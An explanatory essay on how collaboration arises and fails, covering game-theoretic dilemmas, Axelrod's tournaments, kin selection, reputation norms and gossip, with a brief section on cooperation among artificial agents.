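# How collaboration arises and why it fails in human and machine societies

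## What collaboration is and why it is hard

In a collaboration, two or more agents work together towards goals they have jointly formed. An agent here is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, an ape, a company or a computer program. Biologists, economists, psychologists and computer scientists all study how collaboration starts and why it stops, but they have never settled on one vocabulary.

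Cooperation is giving up something, such as time or comfort, in a way that benefits others or the group. Someone who gives blood cooperates, even if they never meet the patient. Coordination is fitting one's actions to those of others so that the combination works. Drivers who all keep to the left coordinate, though none of them gives anything up. Collaboration requires both, and the participants must choose the goal themselves. Two friends rowing across a lake cooperate when each keeps pulling with sore arms, coordinate when they keep the same stroke, and collaborate because they chose the far shore together. Galley slaves pull just as hard and probably keep better time, but they aren't collaborating, because someone else chose the destination.

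The Strüngmann Forum's *How Collaboration Arises and Why It Fails*, a six-day meeting in Frankfurt in May 2022, brought together people from fields including primatology, colonial history and music. They started from a working definition of collaboration as "cooperation between agents toward mutually constructed goals". In the book that came out of the meeting, Paul Verschure's introduction, also titled *How Collaboration Arises and Why It Fails*, describes a chapter on the Dutch Jewish Council under German occupation. The Council believed it could negotiate, but the occupiers dictated the terms. People also call this collaboration, even though the two sides had no mutual goal. Another group questioned whether collaborators need matching goals, since good rules and roles can let people with conflicting aims contribute to one result. The organisers had also arranged interviews with 27 practitioners,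 from trade unions to orchestras, and hardly any of them offered a direct definition of collaboration.

The economist Dennis Snower, one of the book's contributors, defines cooperation as working with others for one's own ends and collaboration as working with them for common ends. His sense of "cooperation" is looser than the one above, which depends on cost. Verschure prefers a continuum that runs from coordination through cooperation to collaboration, and thinks a single group can mix them. This seems more realistic, since a research team may collaborate on its question, cooperate on cleaning the lab and only coordinate its holidays.

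The main puzzle is why agents who would all gain from working together so often fail to do it, and better definitions would not solve it. The standard tools for studying it come from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Two suspects sit in separate cells. Each can stay silent (cooperate with the other suspect) or confess (defect). In points, where more is better, the results look like this, with A's payoff first:

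| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. A scores more by defecting whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) writes the condition for the dilemma as T > R > P > S, and any payoffs in this order produce it. T is the temptation to defect alone (5 in this example), R is the reward for joint cooperation (3), P is the punishment for joint defection (1), and S is the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone (0). Some theorists also require R to be at least the average of T and S. With these numbers, two players who took turns exploiting each other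 would average 2.5 per round, less than the 3 they would each get by always cooperating.

Joint defection is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. You can find the equilibria of a small game by checking each cell in turn. At 3, 3, either player can get 5 by switching. At 5, 0, the player with nothing can switch and get 1. At 1, 1, anyone who switches alone drops to 0, so this cell is the equilibrium. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and here both players would be better off at 3, 3.

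The argument holds even if the suspects trust each other and know nothing about each other's payoffs. If A were certain that B would stay silent, A's best reply would still be to confess.

Real people may not behave this way. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row. The two did not defect in every round. Nash read a draft of Flood's report and replied that this did not count against defecting in a single round. He argued that a hundred linked rounds make a different game, which is too long for people to reason through backwards from the end.

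### Public goods and common pools

A public good is something all members can use whether or not they helped to provide it, and which use does not deplete. Street lighting is close to one. Economists study the problem with a game for several players. Take four people with 20 tokens each. Each decides how many to keep and how many to put into a common project, and every token in the project pays 0.4 to each of the four, contributor or not. A player who contributes g tokens therefore earns

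20 − g + 0.4 × (the sum of all four contributions).

If all four players contribute everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each player earns 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, the project holds 60 tokens and pays each player 24. The three contributors end up with 24 tokens each, while the fourth also keeps the original 20 and ends up with 44. Benefiting from what others contribute without contributing oneself is called free riding.

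A player who contributes a token gives up 1 point and gets back 0.4, a loss of 0.6, while the group as a whole receives 1.6. Giving all 20 tokens therefore leaves a player 12 points worse off, whatever the others do. A free rider keeps those 12 points and leaves each of the other three 8 points worse off. A lone contributor does worse still, ending with 8 points while the others have 28 each. With four players, the dilemma holds whenever each player's return per token is between 0.25 and 1. Below that range the group gets back less than it puts in, and above it contributors gain even from their own tokens.

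A common-pool resource is a shared stock, such as a fishery or a pasture, where whatever one user takes leaves less for the others. Suppose four herders share a pasture. Each can graze one or two cows, and each cow is worth 10 points minus the total number of cows. With one cow each, every herder earns 6. If one herder adds a second cow, the total rises to five, and that herder earns 10 while the others earn 5 each. If all four add a second cow, there are eight cows worth 2 points each, and every herder earns 4. A herder earns more with a second cow whatever the others do, so overgrazing is the only equilibrium.

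In the token game, a player gains 12 points by holding back, whatever the others do. On the pasture, a second cow earns a herder 4 extra points when the others show restraint and only 1 when they don't, so the more carefully a community looks after its resource, the more a single cheat gains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the total benefit from a commons can be highest when restraint is incomplete. On this pasture, five cows yield 25 points in total and four yield 24. A sensible rule would allow the fifth cow, but the herders would then have to agree on whose it is. Elinor Ostrom argued that communities can settle such questions themselves, without leaving them to the market or the state.

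### The stag hunt

All three games so far are social dilemmas: each member gains by not cooperating, though all are better off if all cooperate. Some joint work fails with no such temptation in sight. Brian Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, took up a story from Rousseau about hunters who can catch a deer only together, while any of them can catch a hare alone. With Skyrms's numbers for two hunters:

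| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

This game has two Nash equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. If B hunts stag, A does best to hunt stag too, which yields 4 instead of 3. If B hunts hare, A does best to hunt hare. Both know that they both prefer the stag, but they can still end up with hares because a hunter who hunts stag alone gets nothing.

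A's best choice depends on how likely A thinks B is to turn up. If A puts that probability at p, hunting stag is worth 4p points on average, while hunting hare is worth a certain 3. Stag is the better choice only when p is above three quarters. A hunter who gives even odds expects only 2 points from the stag, so hare is the better choice. Game theorists call the hare equilibrium "risk-dominant" for this reason. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a believable assurance that B will turn up would solve the problem.

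Collaboration gets harder as the group grows. David Hume observed that two neighbours may agree to drain a meadow but a thousand hardly could, and Skyrms reads this as a stag hunt with many players. Suppose a hunt needs all ten hunters, and each is 95% likely to turn up, independently of the rest. The chance that the other nine all turn up is about 63%, which is below the 75% that would justify going. Each hunter would therefore be right to stay away, even though all ten are reliable and want the stag.

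The two kinds of failure are connected, because repeating a prisoner's dilemma can turn it into a stag hunt. Skyrms takes a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and gives it a 60% chance of another round each time, so that a match lasts two and a half rounds on average. A player may always defect, or may cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good. Two conditional cooperators earn 7.5 each, while a defector who meets one earns 7 and the conditional cooperator gets 4. Two defectors earn 5 each. Repetition therefore removes the temptation to defect against a conditional cooperator, but players may still doubt each other, and a player who expects the other to defect does better by defecting too. The two kinds of failure resemble a distinction that one group at the Frankfurt meeting drew between misaligned values and misaligned actions.

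Escaping the bad equilibrium is hard in theory as well. In standard models where successful strategies spread, a population of hare hunters keeps hunting hare because the first few to try for a stag do badly. Skyrms and Robin Pemantle found that a population can escape if agents learn whom to hunt with. Stag hunters gradually find each other and prosper, and stag hunting spreads if the others copy whoever is doing best. This works when agents change partners faster than they change strategies, but the group may well settle on hares if strategies change faster.

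### Knowledge as a public good

Shared knowledge fits the definition of a public good unusually well, because a thousand people can use the same recipe or repair guide without making it less useful to anyone else. Somebody who spends an hour writing up the fix for a common fault may save a thousand readers ten minutes each, about 167 hours in total, but gets back very little of that time. Someone who reads without ever writing is like the free rider who earns 44 points. This applies above all to general knowledge, which is useful to a whole community, rather than to knowledge of one person's own circumstances.

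Knowledge is not used up when people use it, but it can go out of date or be lost. Software changes, doctors revise doses, and the only person who understood the old boiler retires. Suppose a group has a manual with 100 correct entries, and a tenth of the correct entries go out of date each year. Members can keep the total at 100 by writing or correcting ten entries a year. If they do only four a year, the manual will have 94 correct entries after one year and about 61 after ten. The total will keep falling towards 40, the level at which four entries expire each year and members replace all four. Most readers would not notice the decline for the first few years.

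Herders can save a pasture by grazing it less, but reading a manual less does nothing to maintain it, so someone has to keep contributing.

### Machine societies

A machine society is a group of artificial agents whose choices affect one another over time. Many such agents are now language-model agents, programs in which a large language model (a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text) chooses actions, uses tools or exchanges messages over many steps. For the Frankfurt volume, Verschure and Ismael Freire imagined Dusk, a Mars colony run by algorithms and robots without human oversight, and asked what principles of collaboration it would need to survive. The four games apply to such a colony as they do to a village, but artificial players may differ from people in ways that change the results.

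AI agents may be copies of one model. Philosophers have long argued over a prisoner's dilemma between exact replicas, who must make the same choice. Either both cooperate and get 3 each, or both defect and get 1 each, which seems to be a reason to cooperate. With the payoffs above, this reasoning extends to imperfect copies if the chance that they make the same choice is higher than five in seven. Opponents reply that one copy's choice does not cause the other's, so defecting still pays more whatever the other does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that both views still have committed defenders. In practice, copies with different instructions or histories may act differently. Similarity can also be a disadvantage when a task calls for different roles. For example, four copies that reason identically about which fault is most urgent may all set off to repair the same one.

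Artificial agents can also interact much faster than people. They may play thousands of rounds before anyone looks, so a habit of cooperating or cheating could take hold unnoticed. They don't need a body either. The organisers of the Strüngmann Forum asked how far human collaboration depends on having one, and whether the same principles hold for artificial entities. A fine takes money a person wanted for something else, whereas losing points affects a program only as far as its training or instructions make points matter.

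A villager who grazes animals on a shared pasture has purposes of her own, while an AI agent usually gets its task from a developer or a user, who also collects the gains and bears the losses. Two agents that serve rival users may defect against each other because each does its job well. Agents that serve the same user may cooperate and coordinate on a goal that none of them helped to form. Whether they also collaborate depends on how much of the goal the user leaves them to work out together.

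## Reciprocity and reputation, from 1964

Biologists faced the problem of cooperation long before anyone described the prisoner's dilemma. Natural selection favours traits that help an animal leave more offspring, so a tendency to give up food or risk death for others should become rarer. Charles Darwin worried about worker ants and bees, which raise the queen's young and mostly have none of their own. In *The Descent of Man* (1871) he saw a similar problem in people, since a man who would rather die than betray his comrades often leaves no children to inherit his courage.

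Biologists now usually state the puzzle with two quantities. A cooperator gives up c so that someone else gains a larger benefit b, both measured in reproductive success. Suppose c is 1 and b is 3. If everybody helps once and receives help once, each gains 2. A single defector among them receives 3 and gives up nothing, so defectors leave more offspring and their share of the population grows. As they take over, the average gain falls from 2 to 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma with T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c.

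### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the British biologist William Hamilton published a solution for relatives. A gene that makes an animal help its sister can spread even if the helper suffers, because the sister may carry the same gene. Selection favours the help when

r × b > c,

where r, the relatedness, is the probability that the two share a gene through common descent. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, helping a sibling pays (1.5 is more than 1) and helping a cousin doesn't (0.375 is less). The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane had already joked that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins, which are exactly the numbers at which he would break even.

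Hamilton's rule explains much of the cooperation among ants, but people also help those who share no recent ancestor with them. Most studies of who helps whom find that kinship matters, according to *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games*, but people's networks of cooperation are much broader than their families.

### Repeated meetings

In 1971 the American biologist Robert Trivers offered an explanation for why non-relatives help each other. He imagined a drowning man who has a one in two chance of dying if nobody helps. If a passer-by jumps in, there is a one in twenty chance that both drown, and otherwise both survive. Two strangers who each need rescuing once, and who rescue each other, each swap a risk of one in two for two risks of one in twenty. Trivers saw that this invites cheating, since a man who has already been rescued does best not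 to return the help. Cheating is the worse choice only if the two are likely to need each other again and can remember what happened. Helping those who have helped you is called direct reciprocity.

How likely must another meeting be? Take two conditional cooperators like those in Skyrms's repeated game, who defect for good once the other defects. After each round there is a chance w that they play another. If both cooperate throughout, each can expect a total of

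R + wR + w²R + … = R / (1 − w).

A player who defects gets T once and then P in every later round, which comes to

T + wP / (1 − w).

Setting the cooperator's total at or above the defector's, and multiplying both by 1 − w, gives R ≥ T(1 − w) + wP. This rearranges to

w ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threat works only if the chance of another round is at least (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 0.5. At exactly 0.5, both choices are worth 6 points. At 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 points and defecting only 14. At 0.25, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting about 5.3. Waiting to defect later doesn't help, because the match ahead looks the same from every round.

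That last step depends on neither player knowing when the match will end. If both know that round 200 is the last, neither can be punished later for defecting in it, so both defect. That removes the threat of punishment from round 199, and so on back to the first round. The condition makes cooperation possible, but mutual doubt can still prevent it, as in Skyrms's game.

### Axelrod's tournaments

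Theory did not single out one best way to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so in 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod held a contest. He invited researchers who had studied the game to send in computer programs that would play it, and received fourteen. Each program played 200 rounds against every other entry, against a copy of itself and against a program that chose at random. In each round, two programs scored 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 5 and the other scored 0. Two programs that always cooperated would therefore score 600 each over the 200 rounds. Axelrod ranked the programs by their total points.

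The winner was tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, submitted by the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It averaged 504 points per match, against 500 for the runner-up, a program by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi.

Tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent in a match. It exploits the other player only after being exploited itself, so it either draws or finishes 5 points behind. It won the tournament because both players tended to score well in its matches. The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's word for never being the first to defect, and they scored about 600 points against each other.

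Axelrod ran a second tournament with 63 programs, after sending entrants an analysis of the first. This time he didn't tell players how long a match would last. Tit-for-tat won again. Axelrod thought it won because it was nice, quick to retaliate, ready to forgive, free of envy and easy for an opponent to understand. Many later writers treated tit-for-tat as good advice for life.

Amnon Rapoport (not Anatol), Seale and Colman (2015) asked in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* how much of tit-for-tat's success came from the contest itself. They went back to the first tournament's score table and found that the order of the eight nice programs depended largely on how each fared against two programs that were not nice, which Axelrod had called "kingmakers". Tit-for-tat scored 597 points against each of these two, while the program in eighth place scored 307 and 194.

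Rapoport and colleagues then changed the format by dividing the fifteen programs into three groups of five and sending the winner of each group to a final. They repeated this for all 756,756 possible divisions. Tit-for-tat won 11% of these tournaments and Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30%. If the winner were the program that beat the most opponents, as in most sports, tit-for-tat would come last with no wins. However, nice programs, which never defect first, won 99.7% of the two-stage tournaments, so Axelrod's advice to be nice held up much better than tit-for-tat did.

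Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) also reran the second tournament, in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. The original tournament program is lost, but the 63 entries survive in Fortran, an old programming language, and the team got them working again. They played the tournament 25,000 times because some entries make random choices and Axelrod had run it only once. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the reruns. Another 31% went to an entry by Otto Borufsen that plays much like tit-for-tat but can escape long cycles of retaliation. Borufsen's entry might have won Axelrod's tournament if the random choices had gone differently.

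Knight and colleagues also added many newer strategies. They found that the original field had suited tit-for-tat especially well, and that tit-for-tat is hard to move from first place as long as the original entries make up most of the field. Several forgotten entries did well against a more varied field and when moves sometimes went wrong. How well a strategy does depends on which strategies it plays against, so no tournament can find one that is best for all purposes.

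### How mistakes destroy cooperation

Axelrod's programs never made a move by accident, but people press the wrong button, forget appointments and misread each other. If players answer any defection by defecting forever, a single mistake ends cooperation. Tit-for-tat is milder, but after one mistake, two players who use it take turns defecting. The table follows two pairs of players after A defects by accident in round 2. C means cooperate and D means defect, and A's move comes first.

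| Round | Two tit-for-tat players | Two win-stay, lose-shift players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C |
| 2 (A slips) | D, C | D, C |
| 3 | C, D | D, D |
| 4 | D, C | C, C |
| 5 | C, D | C, C |

The tit-for-tat players take turns punishing each other until another slip occurs. That slip may equally well restore cooperation or lead both players to defect, and only a further slip can end mutual defection.

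Over a long match, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four outcomes. A's move in round 10 copies B's in round 9, which copied A's in round 8, so the match consists of two separate chains of copies. Each slip flips one chain from cooperation to defection or back. After enough slips, each chain is equally likely to be in either state, regardless of the state of the other. Each player then averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25 points per round instead of 3. Rarer slips slow the decline but don't change the long-run average.

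Generous tit-for-tat repairs this by sometimes cooperating after a defection. It can't forgive every time, or an opponent would always defect. With a benefit b of 3 and a cost c of 1, mutual cooperation earns each player 2 points per round. Against a player who forgives two thirds of defections, someone who always defects gets 3 points two thirds of the time, also averaging 2 per round. The limit on forgiveness is therefore two thirds in this case and 1 − c/b in general. Two players this generous usually return to mutual cooperation in the round after an accidental defection.

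Another repair is win-stay, lose-shift, in which a player repeats the last move after a good result (5 or 3 points) and switches after a bad one (1 or 0). In the table, A's slip earns 5 points, so A defects again. B gets 0 and switches to defecting. Both then get 1 point, so both switch back to cooperating two rounds after the slip.

A win-stay, lose-shift player who defects by accident against someone who always cooperates will keep defecting, because defection earns more. This stops unconditional cooperators from spreading. The strategy is weak against steady defectors, since it cooperates again every second round. With the payoffs above, a defector averages 3 points per round against it, exactly what two cooperators each earn, so the strategy can only just resist defectors. Tit-for-tat is better at starting cooperation among defectors, while win-stay, lose-shift is better at sustaining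 it once most players cooperate.

In a population where players copy whoever does well, these strengths and weaknesses can produce a cycle. A few tit-for-tat players can spread among defectors because they do well with each other. As they become common, they lose more to accidental feuds, and more generous players overtake them. Once hardly anyone defects on purpose, players who always cooperate do about as well as those who would retaliate, and their numbers can grow by chance. Defectors can then exploit them and spread, so cooperation can collapse without any outside shock, returning the population to where it started.

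### Nowak's five rules

By the 2000s biologists had several explanations for cooperation, each with its own mathematics. In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak (2006) reduced five of them to conditions on the same benefit b and cost c.

| Mechanism | Cooperation can evolve if | Meaning of the symbols | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | r > c/b | r: relatedness | Help goes to genetic relatives |
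| Direct reciprocity | w > c/b | w: chance that the same two meet again | Players remember the last move and make no mistakes |
| Indirect reciprocity | q > c/b | q: chance of knowing someone's reputation | Reputations are accurate |
| Network reciprocity | b/c > k | k: average number of neighbours | Players meet only neighbours, and help all of them or none |
| Group selection | b/c > 1 + n/m | n: largest group size; m: number of groups | Payoffs affect reproduction only slightly, and groups rarely split |

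With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, direct reciprocity requires the chance of another meeting to be more than one third, network reciprocity requires players to have fewer than three neighbours on average, and group selection requires the largest group size to be less than twice the number of groups. The rule for direct reciprocity is the condition derived above, since (T − R) / (T − P) becomes c/b when T is b, R is b − c and P is 0.

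The rule for indirect reciprocity follows from assuming that everyone helps unless they know the other person is a defector. Cooperators then gain b − c on average. If q is the probability of knowing that someone is a defector, a defector gains b × (1 − q) on average, because only people who don't know will help. Cooperators do better when b − c > b × (1 − q), which simplifies to q > c/b.

These conditions are simple, but that limits what they cover. For direct and indirect reciprocity, they specify when a population of cooperators can keep out a rare defector, which is easier than getting cooperation started among defectors. Whether the network rule holds also depends on how players replace each other, as the section on neighbours explains.

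Group selection was the most disputed of the five. In *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*, Traulsen and Nowak (2006) modelled a population divided into groups, where offspring join their parent's group. A group that reaches its maximum size can split in two, and another group then dies out to make room. Defectors reproduce faster within a mixed group, but groups full of cooperators grow faster and split more often. Many small groups favour cooperation because competition between groups then matters more. With ten groups of up to ten members each, the benefit of cooperating must be more than twice its cost, and with only two such groups, more than six times.

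Critics replied that this was kin selection under another name. Since offspring stay in their parent's group, members of a group become more closely related to each other than to outsiders. In 2007 the biologist Laurent Lehmann and three colleagues derived all of Traulsen and Nowak's results from kin selection theory. The quarrel grew in 2010, when Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson argued that biologists did not need kin selection theory to explain insect societies. The following year 137 researchers signed a reply.

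For the splitting groups, at least, the two methods agree on when cooperation spreads, but they divide up the causes differently. Which description is more useful remains an open question, and biologists still disagree about how far the equivalence extends. Either method can still be used to predict whether cooperators will survive in such a population.

### Judging people by what they did to others

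In a large society, people often deal with someone they will never meet again. Indirect reciprocity, helping those known to have helped others, can work there because a third person rewards the helper. In each round of the usual model, two randomly chosen members of a population meet. One, the donor, can give up c so that the other, the recipient, gains b. Others learn what happened and adjust their opinion of the donor.

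Nowak and Karl Sigmund published the best-known early version in 1998. Under their rule, called image scoring, a person's score rises each time they help and falls each time they refuse, and people help those with good scores. Two years later Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski had students play a similar game for money, and those who had been generous to others received more.

Under image scoring, anyone who refuses to help a known defector gets a bad score, so people do better by helping defectors too, and then nobody keeps defectors in check. Mistakes make this worse. If a helpful person means to help but fails once, others refuse to help them, lose their own good scores by refusing, and are then refused help themselves. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reports that later modellers showed image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable when such errors occur.

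The remedy is to take the recipient's reputation into account. The economist Robert Sugden had proposed this in 1986 with the idea of standing, under which refusing to help is wrong only if the recipient deserved help. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, favoured a stricter norm, which differs only in that helping a bad person also earns a bad reputation.

| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
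|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | good | good | good |
| Refuses a good recipient | bad | bad | bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | good | good | bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | bad | good | good |

Pacheco and colleagues simulated competition between groups with different norms, and stern judging won. They thought its clarity helped, since there is always exactly one right thing to do, and a person with a bad reputation can regain a good one with a single correct act.

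Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched more widely, letting the judgment of a donor depend on the donor's action and both people's reputations. This gives eight situations and so 2⁸ = 256 ways of judging. The donor's decision to help can also depend on both reputations, which gives 2⁴ = 16 rules for when to help. Among the 4,096 combinations, they found eight that sustain cooperation and that defectors can't invade. Theorists call these the "leading eight" and number them L1 to L8. Simple standing is L3 and stern judging is L6. All eight have the same rules for judging a donor who faces a good recipient.

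### When people disagree about who is good

In their search, Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that one observer sees each act and tells everybody, so the whole population always agrees on who is good, even when the observer is mistaken.

If people instead judge for themselves, a single misreading can divide them even when they all follow the same norm. Suppose everyone thinks well of Ben except Ann, who once mistook a gift from him for a refusal. She refuses to help him, as the norm requires, and onlookers think badly of her for refusing a good man. When they later refuse to help Ann, they believe they are doing right, but Ann thinks well of herself and so thinks badly of them.

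*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) tested all eight norms under these conditions. It simulated populations of 50 in which helping raised the recipient's payoff by 5 and lowered the donor's by 1. Each onlooker had a 90% chance of seeing an interaction and a 5% chance of misreading it. Players could follow the norm, always cooperate or always defect, and tended to copy whoever earned more.

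Under L3, L4, L5 and L6, players followed the norm less than 1% of the time and defectors took over almost completely. These norms give a bad person a good reputation for refusing to help another bad person, so defectors can gain good reputations by refusing each other. When a third of the population always defected, followers of these norms thought well of 31% to 50% of the defectors. Stern judging, the most successful norm under shared information, misjudged defectors most often, and its followers' opinions ended up no better than chance. L8 lasted half the time, but its followers came to think badly of everyone and never helped anybody.

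Only L1, L2 and L7 preserved any cooperation. Populations with L1 or L7 went through a cycle like the one for direct reciprocity, in which unconditional cooperators displaced the norm's followers, defectors displaced the cooperators, and the followers eventually returned. These populations followed the norm 30% of the time with L1 and 24% with L7.

L2, called consistent standing, did far better, at 89%. It also prescribes one right action in every situation, but it is less harsh than stern judging because two people with bad reputations should help each other. Still, average cooperation under L2 rarely went above 65%. A population that follows it always recovers from a single disagreement, but recovery can take so long that new errors occur before it is complete.

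These results depend on a small set of competing strategies, and the norms still fail when more are added. Hilbe and colleagues found that even L2 can lose to strategies that differ from it in a single entry of its rules.

Forgiveness, which repaired tit-for-tat, helps much less here. It settles the matter between two people who play only with each other, but in a larger group other people still have to judge it. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (2021) tests two kinds of forgiveness. People can sometimes think well of someone the norm condemns, or they can sometimes help a person they still think is bad. Generous opinions add to the disagreement and let defectors in. A little generous help increases cooperation under a few norms, but never leads to full cooperation.

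### Gossip and shared judgement

The agents in the 2018 simulations did not talk to each other, as real people do. Hilbe and colleagues cite an experiment in which gossip changed people's beliefs and aligned their behaviour, even though they had all seen the same events. The researchers suggested that norms which fail when people judge privately might work once people share and discuss what they know.

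*Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) brings the optimistic and pessimistic models into one framework and finds that the outcome depends on how strongly people's opinions are correlated. If opinions are statistically independent, no norm can keep cooperation stable. That dependence on correlation explains why the older work favoured stern norms and the newer work lenient ones, since strictness helps only where people agree on who deserves it.

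Mari Kawakatsu, Taylor Kessinger and Joshua Plotkin, also in 2024, modelled how gossip leads people to agree about each other's reputations. In their model people either swap opinions with randomly chosen peers or consult a single source. The two kinds of gossip are mathematically equivalent after adjusting for the amount of each. Below a certain amount of gossip, opinions differ too much for cooperation to last. Biased gossip can help or harm cooperation, depending on the direction and size of the bias.

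Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, study populations in which people see only some of what donors do, and also consider the effect of punishment. When people miss an act, they can come to disagree about the donor even if nobody misreads what happened. An onlooker who misses Ben's gift keeps an old opinion of him, while those who saw it may change theirs.

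People can also lie, which the standard models leave out. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) mentions two computer studies in which players could fake their own reputation or misrepresent someone else's. When outside information became unreliable, the players tended to ignore it and rely on their own experience, which is no help with a stranger. Gossip makes people's opinions more alike whether it is true or false, so it can save cooperation only if enough of it is honest.

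*The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) treats gossip as a separate decision, so each agent needs one policy for how to act towards a partner and another for what to tell others about a donor. Stern judging makes these policies hard to learn from observation, because the same act of help can bring praise or blame depending on the recipient's reputation. Designers of reputation systems for AI agents will have to deal with both decisions.

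### Neighbours and chosen partners

Reputation is unnecessary if cooperators mostly meet each other. In a network, each player deals with only a few neighbours, so cooperators can form clusters and help each other, while defectors exploit only those at the edge. Nowak's condition for cooperation is that the benefit-to-cost ratio must exceed the average number of neighbours. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, cooperators can prevail on a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, but not on a square grid, where everyone has four.

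The number of neighbours, k, appears in the rule roughly because a cooperator helps all of them. When a player dies, its neighbours compete to fill the gap. Because cooperators cluster, a cooperator among these neighbours has on average one more cooperating neighbour than a defector has, and so gains an extra b. But it also loses c for each of its own k neighbours, so it has the advantage if b is more than k × c. The advantage disappears if a successful player reproduces first and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour, because cooperators at the edge of a cluster then mostly compete with the neighbours they have just helped.

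Experiments with people on fixed networks gave mixed results. In 2012 a group in Spain had 1,229 secondary school students play a prisoner's dilemma on two large networks and found no more cooperation than in groups without structure. In 2014 David Rand, Nowak and two colleagues varied the benefit of cooperating and the number of neighbours. Cooperation held steady when the benefit-to-cost ratio was higher than the number of neighbours, and declined otherwise. This agrees with the rule, but in ordinary life the benefit-to-cost ratio of cooperating is rarely higher than the number of people someone deals with.

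People can usually choose whom they deal with, though. Rand, Samuel Arbesman and Nicholas Christakis tested the effect of this choice in 2011 with 785 people recruited online. In each round, participants chose whether to pay to give all their neighbours a benefit worth twice its cost. In some sessions the network was fixed. In others, some pairs got a chance after each round to make or break a link, and the person deciding could see how the other had behaved. Cooperation stayed high when 30% of pairs got this chance each round. It declined when the share was only 10%, much as it did when the network was fixed or when the experimenters reshuffled it at random. Participants tended to drop defectors and to keep or seek out cooperators.

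Skyrms and Pemantle's stag hunters also needed to change partners quickly to escape the bad equilibrium. Leaving a partner is a mild punishment that falls only on the defector, whereas a tit-for-tat player in a larger group has to withhold help from everyone at once. But leaving requires somewhere else to go, so people who share a single fishery or climate can't drop the neighbours who overuse it.

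### What the models leave out

The players in these models are simple. They choose between helping and not helping, they know what counts as help, and they usually remember one move or one reputation. Barfuss, Flack and colleagues object in *Collective cooperative intelligence* (2025) that much of the theory neglects how individuals think and how their surroundings change. People look ahead, guess at each other's intentions and adapt. The researchers also note that reciprocity is hard to stabilise in large groups of mostly anonymous people, where modern societies need it most.

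The psychologist Michael Tomasello objects more basically to treating altruism as the central puzzle. Since Darwin, people have asked why anyone would make a sacrifice for somebody else. In *Two key steps in the evolution of human cooperation* (2012), Tomasello, Melis and colleagues propose that human cooperation began with joint work from which everybody gained, which is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma. Their account, the interdependence hypothesis, has two steps.

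In the first step, early humans came to depend on foraging together. Someone who can't eat without a partner has an interest in keeping that partner alive and well, so they benefit from helping even if the partner never returns the favour. People also had reason to avoid partners who took more than their share. Those who were good at forming a joint goal and dividing up roles got more food, and these skills developed beyond those of other apes.

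In the second step, groups grew and competed with each other. People now depended on their whole group, including members they hardly knew. Shared customs, norms and institutions let people work with them, because everyone in the group knew how things were done and could expect others to know too.

Tomasello and colleagues contrast their interdependence hypothesis with the "Big Mistake" hypothesis, which holds that human generosity evolved in small groups where almost everyone was a relative or someone they would meet again. On that view, people who tip a waiter in a foreign city are following instincts that no longer fit their circumstances. The interdependence hypothesis doesn't rely on such a mismatch. Unlike the reciprocity models, it also predicts that working together itself makes people share more fairly.

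Katharina Hamann, Felix Warneken, Julia Greenberg and Tomasello tested this with pairs of three-year-olds in *Collaboration encourages equal sharing in children but not in chimpanzees* (2011). The children could get toys from an apparatus that left one child with three and the other with one. In one condition they had to pull together to get the toys. In others, they worked side by side but each pulled alone, or the toys were already there when they arrived. The child with three was much more likely to even out the toys after pulling together than in the other conditions. Chimpanzees in a similar task with food shared no more after working together than when the food came without work.

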